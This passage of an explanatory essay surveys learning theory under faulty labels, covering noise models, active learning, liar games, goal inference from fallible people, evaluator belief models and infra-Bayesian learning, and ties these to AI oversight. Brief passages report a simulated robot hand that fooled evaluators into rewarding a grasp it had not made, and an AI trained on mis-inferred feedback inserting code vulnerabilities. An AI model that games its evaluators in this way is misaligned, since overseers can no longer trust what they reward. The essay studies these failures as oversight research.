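labels are enough. With a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,300 labels at η = 0.1, compared with 1,700 perfect labels and the 350,000 that protect against arbitrary errors. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite classes, with the VC dimension in place of ln N and some extra logarithms.

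The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand, because it can estimate η from the lowest contradiction rate of any rule in the class. Finding the rule with the fewest contradictions can still take too much computing time. Angluin and Laird show that this search is NP-complete even for rules that accept an item only if it has every feature on some list. They avoid the search by testing each feature separately, which gives a nearly correct rule but not always the one with the fewest contradictions.

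### A cap on every item

A low overall error rate doesn't protect a learner if raters pass 60 per cent of courteous frauds, because the rule that best fits their labels then passes every courteous fraud. *Massart noise* excludes such cases by capping every item's flip probability at η, which is below one half. An adversary can choose any probability up to the cap for each item. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, point out that random flips are the special case in which every item's flip probability is η. With unlimited computing time, Massart noise is no harder than random flips at rate η, because labels that flip less often are more informative.

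Massart noise can be much harder for fast learners than random flips. Fast algorithms have been able to learn halfspaces to any accuracy from randomly flipped labels since the 1990s. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found the first fast algorithm for learning halfspaces under Massart noise that works for every source of items. It looks for a halfspace that is reliable on items far from its boundary, keeps that halfspace's verdicts on those items, and repeats the search on the rest. The combined rule contradicts at most a share η + ε of the labels.

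That guarantee depends on the cap, which can be far above OPT. Suppose raters are wrong 40 per cent of the time on the 2 per cent of messages that are ambiguous, and never wrong on the rest. The best halfspace might contradict only 0.8 per cent of the labels, while the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most about 40 per cent. In 2022 Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel proved that no efficient statistical query learner can guarantee an error below the cap, even when OPT is close to zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in the same year that if LWE is hard enough, no fast algorithm of any kind can get below some constant multiple of the cap. Kou and Meka cite this hardness as one reason researchers make assumptions about where the items come from.

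An adversary who can only reduce the number of errors still makes the problem harder, because the standard correction for random flips divides every average by the same 1 − 2η. If some items flip at 40 per cent and others never do, the learner doesn't know how much to correct each average.

A cap is also unrealistic for items near the border between acceptable and unacceptable, where raters may be close to tossing a coin. *Tsybakov noise* allows such items as long as they are rare. The share of items whose flip probability is within t of one half must be at most of order t^{α/(1−α)}, where α is between 0 and 1. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed is of order

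(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε^{2−α},

which closes a gap that had been open for twenty years. At ε = 0.01 the factor 1/ε^{2−α} is 1,000 when α is one half. It approaches 100 as α approaches 1, where the condition becomes a cap, and 10,000 as α approaches 0, where the errors can be arbitrary. Their learner divides the items into regions with similar noise levels and picks a rule from the class that does well in each.

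### Errors placed by an adversary

In 1985 Valiant proposed a harsher model, *malicious noise*. Each time the learner draws an example, with probability η an adversary can replace it with any message and label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let this adversary know the true rule and the learner's internal state. They wanted to assume nothing about the errors because hardware faults, for instance, can corrupt data unpredictably.

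Suppose two rules differ only on one stock message, which makes up a share p of all messages. The adversary uses every opportunity to insert that message with the wrong label. It then appears with the right label in a share (1 − η)p of the examples and with the wrong label in a share η. If p = η/(1 − η), these are equal, and the sample looks the same whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of p. Accuracy ε is therefore possible only if

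η < ε/(1 + ε).

The marketplace must keep malicious errors below 0.99 per cent to get within 1 per cent of the truth. If the errors were random flips instead, a 10 per cent error rate (η = 0.1) would only have required more labels.

No amount of data removes this limit, and the number of examples needed rises steeply as η approaches it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when η is below the limit by Δ. At ε = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 for Δ = 0.001 and a million for Δ = 0.0001.

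A learner designed for perfect labels can again serve as a component of a noise-tolerant one, but only at low error rates. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall a conversion by Kearns and Li that takes any fast learner for perfect labels that uses m examples and makes it tolerate malicious errors at a rate of order (ln m)/m. The conversion runs the learner on many separate samples and tests the resulting rules on further data. With m = 1,000 and an error rate η of 0.7 per cent, about one sample in a thousand contains no errors, so a few thousand attempts will probably include a clean one.

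The learner can also halve the error by tossing a coin to decide its verdict whenever the disputed message appears. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomized verdicts give the same improvement for every class of finite VC dimension d. They reduce the error from η/(1 − η) to ½ · η/(1 − η) + ε, using on the order of d/ε² examples.

*Nasty noise*, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, lets the adversary read the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. The stock message can now make up a share 2η of all messages. The adversary reverses half of the stock message's labels, so the learner sees an even split whichever rule is true. A learner that gives fixed verdicts therefore can't guarantee an error below 2η. Blanc proves that randomized verdicts lower the limit to 1.5η, or to η if the learner also has a trustworthy supply of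 unlabelled messages. A marketplace has plenty of unlabelled messages, and they meet this condition if the adversary can't tamper with them.

The table gives the lowest error, measured against the true rule, that a learner can guarantee at η = 0.1 with unlimited data and computing time.

| Error model | What the adversary controls | Fixed verdicts | Randomized verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing | As low as desired | As low as desired |
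| Massart | Each item's flip probability, up to 10% | As low as desired | As low as desired |
| Malicious | Message and label, in a random tenth of examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, labels only | Labels, in a tenth of examples it selects | 20% | 10% |
| Nasty | Message and label, in a tenth of examples it selects | 20% | 15% |

The figures for fixed verdicts depend on one message making up a large share of the total. Blanc shows that if no message is that common, a learner can turn randomized verdicts into fixed ones with about the same error.

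For fast learners, the gap between malicious and nasty noise depends on how much the learner knows about the source of the items. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that if a fast learner handles malicious errors at rate η for every source, another fast learner handles nasty errors at the same rate, with its error rising from ε to about ε(1 − η) + η. If the learner only has to handle one known source, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Assuming standard cryptography is possible, they construct classes that a fast learner can handle with malicious errors at rate η, but on which no fast learner can reach even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty errors at a hundredth of that rate.

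The construction exploits the traces that an adversary leaves. A malicious adversary can't choose which correct examples to remove, so if it adds a wrongly labelled copy of a message already in the sample, the two copies contradict each other. The contradiction is evidence that the adversary targeted that message. A nasty adversary can replace the correct copy and leave no contradiction. Many natural algorithms ignore contradictory pairs, and for them the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty errors differ by at most a factor of about two. The huge gap therefore probably has little bearing on ordinary classes.

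### Ten questions and one wrong answer

In all these models the learner takes whatever examples arrive. A learner that chooses its examples can need exponentially fewer labels, as an example in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows. Suppose every message has a risk score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raters want to block everything above a cut-off the learner doesn't know. The learner first asks about a message with score 0.5. If the rater would pass it, the cut-off is higher and the learner asks about 0.75. Otherwise it asks about 0.25. Each answer halves the range where the cut-off could be, so after ten correct answers the range is 1/1024 wide and the error is below 0.001. With randomly chosen messages, the same accuracy takes about 3,000 labels at 95 per cent confidence. In this example, choosing the messages reduces the number of labels needed for error ε from order 1/ε to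 order log(1/ε).

One early mistake ruins the search. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the rater wrongly passes the message at 0.5. The learner then searches only between 0.5 and 1. The rater correctly answers "block" to every later question, so the learner settles on a cut-off just above 0.5 and misjudges 20 per cent of messages. The same mistake on the tenth question would have led it to misjudge at most about 0.1 per cent. At η = 0.1, all ten answers are right only 35 per cent of the time.

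If each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, even when a question is repeated, repeating the questions solves the problem. Asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer brings the chance of a wrong step anywhere in the search below 3 per cent, for a total of 70 questions. At η = 0.4 the same reliability takes nearly 200 repeats of each question, but the number of different questions still grows only with log(1/ε).

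Repeating a question doesn't correct a *persistent error*, which recurs each time the learner asks. A rater who misunderstands a message will usually misunderstand it again. If persistent errors are independent from one message to the next, the learner can instead ask about other messages with nearly the same score. Asking several raters helps if they don't share the misunderstanding. Neither remedy works when all the raters approve every courteous fraud, because they then make the same error on all the similar messages.

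### Playing against a liar

Errors can also come from an opponent who chooses when to lie. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, analyse a version of Twenty Questions in which one player thinks of one of n objects and may answer up to a fraction r of the questions falsely. The other player must identify the object with certainty. On the order of log n questions are enough if r is below a threshold, but no number is enough if r is above it.

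The threshold is 1/4 if the liar sees all q questions before answering any. Each object corresponds to a list of q true answers. If the lists of two objects differ in at most 2rq places, the liar can give answers halfway between them, which takes at most rq lies whichever object is the true one. Every pair of lists must therefore differ in more than 2rq places. But in any large collection of yes-or-no lists, some pair differs in at most about half the places, so 2r must be below 1/2, which puts r below 1/4.

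If the questioner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, the threshold rises to 1/3. Suppose three objects are left. For any question, at least two of them share the same answer, and the liar gives that answer, so each answer is false for at most one object. To eliminate an object, the questioner needs more than q/3 answers that are false for it. That leaves fewer than 2q/3 false answers for the other two objects together, and from then on the liar chooses which of the two each answer counts against. The liar can therefore keep both within q/3, and the questioner can't tell them apart.

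The threshold rises again, to 1/2, if the share of lies must not exceed r at any point in the game. The liar then can't tell all the permitted lies early, when a false answer does the most damage to a binary search. For any r below 1/2, the first two answers have to be true. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) works out the corresponding thresholds for games that restrict the kinds of question.

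A questioner can use far fewer questions than repeating each one would take. Seven truthful answers identify one of 100 objects, since 2^7 = 128. Ten answers aren't enough if one may be a lie, by a counting argument in Spencer (2003), *LIAR!*. For each object, the liar can answer ten questions in 11 ways, truthfully or with a lie in one of ten places. That makes 1,100 possibilities for 100 objects, but there are only 1,024 sequences of ten yes-or-no answers, so some sequence fits two objects. Eleven questions are enough, by a formula that Andrzej Pelc published in 1987, while asking each of the seven questions three times would take 21.

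The limit of one lie in three can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.99 per cent limit on malicious errors, because the two limits count different things. In the game, every false answer counts towards the liar's limit, so the questioner can return to a disputed point until the liar has no lies left. Raters who misjudge courteous fraud have no such limit. They can repeat the same wrong verdict a thousand times, and courteous fraud will still make up only 8 per cent of messages.

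### Active learning with faulty labels

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which messages to send to the raters from a large unlabelled supply. Even with perfect labels, how many labels this saves depends on the class of rules being learned. Suppose the raters block only scores in some narrow range, such as 0.412 to 0.413. Every answer is "acceptable" until the learner picks a score in that range, so it needs on the order of 1/ε questions, about as many as with random messages.

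The *star number* of a class measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of items for which the class contains a starting rule and, for each item, another rule that disagrees with it on that item and none of the others. It is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for ranges. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that with perfect labels, active learning brings clear savings when the star number is much smaller than d/ε. With Massart noise, it is enough for the star number to be much smaller than (1 − 2η)d/ε. For cut-offs with ε = 0.001 and a high cap of η = 0.4, the star number is 2 and (1 − 2η)d/ε is 200, so active learning still brings clear savings.

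Arbitrary errors destroy the exponential saving. In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen showed that an active learner then faces the problem of telling two nearly fair coins apart. Suppose one message makes up a share 2·OPT of the total, and raters block it with probability slightly above or slightly below one half. Choosing the wrong verdict costs the learner an extra error of ε if the probability is about ε/(4·OPT) away from one half. Detecting a bias that small takes a number of answers of order

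OPT²/ε²,

even if the learner asks about nothing else. At OPT = 0.07 and ε = 0.001 this is 4,900, leaving out constants, where ten perfect answers were enough to find a cut-off.

The bound is harmless as long as ε is well above OPT, and the first algorithm for agnostic active learning used this. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published it in 2006 as A², for "agnostic active". It keeps every rule that could still be the best and asks only about messages on which those rules disagree. It drops a rule only when the labels show, after allowing for sampling error, that another rule is better, so a single wrong answer can't eliminate the best rule. For cut-offs, Balcan and colleagues proved that A² needs roughly log(1/ε) labels while ε is more than 16 times OPT. If OPT is 0.05 per cent, this holds until ε falls to 0.8 per cent. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes A² as the first real progress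 on the agnostic problem, though the original analysis of A² showed savings only in special cases, such as cut-offs and halfspaces on evenly spread data.

Researchers then spent two decades asking whether every class benefits, and in 2025 Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class does. The main term in the number of labels is the one for ordinary learning multiplied by a factor proportional to OPT. With OPT = 0.07, leaving out constants, an active learner needs about a fourteenth as many labels when ε is very small. This saving stays the same as ε shrinks further, whereas with perfect labels the advantage for cut-offs keeps growing.

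In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) compare their learner with the best possible one for the same class of rules and source of messages. If any algorithm can bring the error to within a constant multiple of the noise rate with m questions, theirs can do so with about m log N, where N is the number of rules. They also prove that reducing the log N factor is NP-hard. The algorithm's guarantee allows an error of several times the noise rate, so it avoids the range of ε where Kääriäinen's bound is severe.

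### Questions about invented items

A *membership query* lets the learner make up an item and ask for its label, instead of choosing from a supply. This can make a hard problem easy. Nobody has a fast method for learning parity from random strings when a tenth of the labels are wrong. With membership queries, the learner can take a random string, ask for its label, change one bit and ask again. If that bit counts towards the parity, the true labels differ. At η = 0.1 each comparison is right 82 per cent of the time, so the learner repeats it on several random strings and takes the majority answer. About 50 random strings, each with its 1,000 one-bit changes, are enough to recover a 1,000-bit secret with 95 per cent confidence, which takes roughly 50,000 queries. The method works even if the errors are persistent, as long as they are independent from string to string.

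If the errors can be arbitrary, this advantage disappears for learners that must handle every source of items. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if such a learner can agnostically learn a class in polynomial time with membership queries, another polynomial-time learner can do so without them. The new learner takes a large labelled sample and runs the original learner, L, on examples drawn only from it. When L queries a message outside the sample, the new learner answers "acceptable" without consulting anyone. That message has zero probability among L's examples, so the answer doesn't affect any rule's error, and L's guarantee covers arbitrary labels. L must therefore return a rule that fits the sample almost as well as the best rule in the class does. If the sample is much larger than the number of examples L uses, that rule also does nearly as well on fresh messages.

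The argument fails with perfect labels, because an invented answer might then contradict every rule that fits the sample, and L's guarantee would no longer apply. It also fails when L only has to handle one known source, because L may rely on facts about that source that aren't true of the sample. For one such source, strings drawn uniformly at random, Feldman constructed a class that is easy to learn agnostically with membership queries but hard without them, assuming standard cryptography is possible.

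Choosing the questions can also raise human raters' error rate. A binary search sends raters the messages closest to the cut-off, which people find hardest. Items the learner invents can be even harder. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang reported in 1992 that when a learner composed images of handwritten characters for people to label, many were hybrids that nobody could recognize. An error rate measured on randomly chosen items therefore poorly predicts the error rate on the items a learner asks about. The same is true in debate, where the AIs choose which questions reach the human judge.

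## Theorems on inferring goals from fallible people

A person's behaviour can also serve as an oversight label. Someone who picks the cheaper of two phones reveals something about what they want, and an AI that worked out the goal behind many such choices might pursue it better than the person does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer that goal by finding a *reward function*, a score for each action in each situation, that explains the person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The labels are faulty because people make mistakes, and the learner has to work out which actions were mistakes.

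### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano removes every other difficulty by assuming that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to infer roughly what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

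Better prediction can't solve this problem, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. An AI that follows the table does what the person would do, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to work out which entries to change. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Training for accuracy won't produce one, because the table doesn't mark which actions are mistakes.

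Researchers had used simple error models. Some added random noise to the record of a person's actions, and others assumed that people choose at random but favour better actions. Christiano accepts that such models work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would for designing a city or running a company. He suspects that describing how people fall short of their goals is no easier than describing human behaviour in full.

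This idealization assumes ideal data and an ideal computer but, unlike perfect oversight, leaves the person fallible. If the person never erred, copying the table would be enough and there would be no problem to study. Because this is a relaxed problem, real learners also face any obstacle that remains in it.

To avoid disasters, a developer might not need a complete model of human error. It could be enough to model the mistakes that would lead people to approve something catastrophic, even if the AI never learns which city plan they would prefer. Christiano came to favour methods that use people's behaviour to guide a long process of deliberation, instead of trying to infer a goal from that behaviour.

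### Why every goal fits every behaviour

Suppose a customer of the marketplace always buys a used phone over a new one. An AI assistant that will shop for this customer could explain these choices in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Reward for used | Reward for new | How the customer chooses | What the assistant should buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward | Used |
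| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower reward | New |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys used out of habit | Either |

All three predict every purchase correctly, so no further purchases can decide between them.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this happens with any behaviour. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and bias. The pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any R at all, a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives satisfies this equation, so every reward function fits. The anti-rational explanation is just as easy to construct. Given a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

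(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in this kind of inference. One is that doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Others disappear once the learner has seen optimal behaviour in enough different environments. More observation can't remove the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong describe, because they assume the learner already knows the whole policy.

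The ambiguity can also lead to large losses. With rewards between −1 and 1, the assistant's worst possible loss on one phone is 2, when it buys the phone worth −1 and leaves the one worth 1. If it can't tell which phone is which, tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller one. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever a learner does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the worst possible.

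### Why simple explanations don't help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that preferring simple explanations favours the wrong ones.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, because applying p to R yields π. An explanation made up of the program for π and a short instruction is therefore close to the shortest possible. The indifferent explanation, which consists of π and a reward of zero everywhere, is hardly longer. Another explanation of about the same length gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to the rational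 one, which takes only a few more symbols.

An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to include which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include many such facts. If they add 1,000 bits to the program, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit favours the indifferent explanation by a factor of 2^1000.

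This last step is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by noting that human judgments about what is rational vary across cultures and even within one person, and that attempts to find a simple theory of rationality have long failed. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the single symbol 0, but only if they already knew that explanation.

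### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer one another's goals every day and often agree on them. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few modest ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

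The theorems on random label errors already contain such an assumption. If raters flip a random tenth of the labels, the sample looks the same as if the opposite rule were true and they flipped nine tenths. Angluin and Laird's learner finds the true rule only because Angluin and Laird assume an error rate below one half, which can't be verified from the labels alone.

To infer people's goals, it might help to assume that they get easy decisions right more often than hard ones. Suppose a customer chooses the cheaper of two identical phones, then signs up for an instalment plan that costs more than the full price. Under this assumption, the assistant can infer from the first choice that the customer cares about money and treat the second as a miscalculation. Without it, the assistant couldn't rule out that the customer enjoys paying interest. The assumption is modest, but the assistant would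 still need some model of human thinking to recognize which decisions are hard.

### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be imperfect, and a small flaw can reverse the conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. The learner is given the cost of the work and must infer how much Alice values finishing. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rationality plus random noise is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper. A learner that allows for procrastination, by assuming Alice may give extra weight to immediate costs, never reaches that conclusion.

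A model that predicts a person's behaviour well may still be wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the tasks lead to the goal would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

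*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the learner's model of a person can distort the reward it infers. A numerical parameter θ describes the reward, and the learner picks the θ that makes the person's observed actions most likely under its model. The paper measures the model's error by *KL divergence*, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

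Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a true model arbitrarily close to the assumed one that leads to a very different reward. The squared error in θ exceeds half its maximum possible value.

A version of their example shows how. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 tend to prefer high numbers, and people with θ near 0 low ones. The learner sees someone pick 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times likelier than the learner's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth wide, they land in it only about once in a thousand choices, so the model still describes them almost perfectly. Yet someone who knew about the quirk would infer from the choice of 0.9 that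 θ is below 0.001.

Such a quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner happens to observe, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their second theorem excludes it with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less likely, raising θ further can't make it likely again. Let c be a positive number that measures how sharply the data single out one value of θ. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

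(2/c) × (KL divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour).

With c = 2 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.1, and halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the condition fails even without a contrived quirk. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could infer a disastrously wrong reward without noticing.

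The bound is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem because the divergence compares what the person does with what the model predicts for someone who has the person's *true* reward. A model that assumes an anti-rational customer is rational predicts every purchase if it also assumes the opposite of the customer's true reward. Given the true reward, it predicts the opposite purchases, so the divergence is large. A developer therefore can't confirm that the divergence is small just by checking the model's predictions.

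Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grid worlds. A simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30 per cent chance of slipping in another direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to the future. With both kinds of people, the error in the inferred value grew gradually with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's location.

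In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play put the landing pad in the wrong place, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitated play into its model of the players. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers could improve its model because they already had a policy that imitated the players. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

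### Modelling what evaluators believe

Evaluators sometimes make mistakes because they have false beliefs about what an AI has done. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the hand's behavior. A learner that knew what they believed could have inferred that they approved of grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this kind of correction succeeds.

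The theorems assume that a person values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features. Suppose an evaluator of computer code gives a weight of −5 to a security vulnerability, −2 to a syntax error, 1 to simplicity and 3 to validity. The learner doesn't know these weights, but it knows which features each program has and which ones the evaluator perceives. One valid program has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so the evaluator gives it a score of 3 when it deserves −2.

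If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, the weight on vulnerabilities never affects a score. The feedback would fit a weight of +5 as well as −5, and an AI trained on +5 would insert vulnerabilities on purpose. But if the evaluator notices the vulnerability in one other valid program and gives that program a score of −2, the learner can work out the weight. It already knows that validity is worth 3, so the vulnerability must be worth −5. It can then correct the first program's score to −2.

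In general, the correction works if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has perceived. The true value of any outcome is then the same weighted sum of the evaluator's scores, because scores add up in the same way. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property *complete*. The theorem doesn't require the evaluator to perceive every program correctly.

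The same reasoning could correct for marketplace raters who pass every courteous fraud. If the learner knows that the raters mistake courteous frauds for honest messages, it can infer from their verdicts on crude frauds that they object to fraud, and apply this to the courteous ones. This inference depends on knowing what the raters get wrong. Such knowledge may be hard to obtain when an AI is more capable than its evaluators, since someone has to know, for example, that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in the first program.

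Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A developer can use a larger belief model, as long as it can express every combination of true values and feedback that the correct one allows. If the larger model is also complete, the learner still infers the right values. But a larger model may leave more ambiguity, which then takes more varied feedback to remove. Lang and Forré suggest building the larger model from the internal features of large AI models, which might contain human concepts in a form that a linear map can extract. Their examples are all theoretical, and the suggestion is a starting point for experiments.

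### Hypotheses that leave things open

Even a large model of a person will leave things out. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

A standard Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis in its class a probability and updates these as evidence arrives. Its main guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is in the class. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example where it is not. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, but the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 tosses, ending in 16 heads, the learner's estimated chance of another head is two thirds, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. The learner repeats this mistake after every run, and each time it is wrong for longer.

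The true hypothesis is likely to be missing from the learner's hypothesis class when the environment contains people, or other AIs, that are as complex as the learner. It can also be missing for a logical reason. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so at least one player's assumption can be false.

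An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Gelb uses a bet to compare this with Bayesian reasoning. A questioner picks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. The other player may bet on it, winning $1.10 for a correct answer and losing $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But the questioner can predict both the true answers and Bob's, and picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way the questioner might choose, and refuses to bet because she would lose money on average under the worst of them.

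Kosoy and Pathak study this kind of choice in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only the outcome of that action. If h(x) is the set of distributions that hypothesis h allows after action x, and r is the reward, then the value of x is

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected r under P.

Let V* be the highest value of any action under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret over T rounds is TV* minus its expected total reward. The learner is compared with what the best action could *guarantee*, rather than with the best rule in a class, as in agnostic learning. The hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed.

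Kosoy had earlier proved that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of these problems, with no limit on computing time. The 2026 paper gives a polynomial-time learner for a special case, in which unknown linear equations connect the action with the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible after each action. It repeatedly takes the action whose worst outcome in the region is best. If the results stay inside the region, the learner receives nearly V* per round. If they fall outside, it enlarges the region. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume, so the learner needs only about log T of them.

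With blocks of n repetitions, the total regret is about n log n + T/√n. The best choice of n makes this of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The final version ends a block as soon as the results depart far enough from the region, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes.

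The special case is narrow because it requires the possible actions and outcomes to form balls. If the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead, the problem is NP-hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the action with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

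Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two slot machines, one that paid out 70 per cent of the time and one that paid out 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also carried a chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assigned only a 1 per cent probability to the world being risky had a median regret of 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not commit to any such probability, had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent.

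But a Bayesian agent with the correct probability did equally well, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came from the other agent's mistaken belief. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

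### How much the worst-case guarantee is worth

An agent can have low regret against V* and still get poor results. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine because its probability never falls below 0.4. If the first machine's probability is in fact always 0.7 and the second's is always 0.4, the agent gives up an average of 0.3 per round, yet its regret in Kosoy's sense is zero. Aryal and colleagues defend the agent's choice on the grounds that an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its probability of paying.

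*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay by a participant in a research training programme, judges the general guarantees so far "pretty weak". They cover an imaginary adversary who obeys one of the agent's hypotheses and otherwise makes things as bad as possible. Such an adversary would never give the agent a long run of good luck, so the guarantees hardly restrict what the agent does after one. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns. The rain then stops and the agent finds a coin, which together matter more to it than avoiding a burn. If none of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, the guarantee still holds even if the agent touches the stove.

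The essay does show an improvement over Bayesian learning. Suppose something bad happens on exactly those steps whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, about 61 per cent of steps. If none of its hypotheses describes this pattern, a Bayesian agent can meet its guarantee and still make a needless mistake on every step. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the hypothesis that nothing bad happens on steps divisible by 4 or 9. An adversary bound by that hypothesis could make 67 per cent of steps bad, but would gain by making only 61 per cent bad if that provoked constant mistakes. An agent with low regret under the hypothesis therefore can't make constant mistakes. How many such partial hypotheses an agent would need in the real world is an open question.

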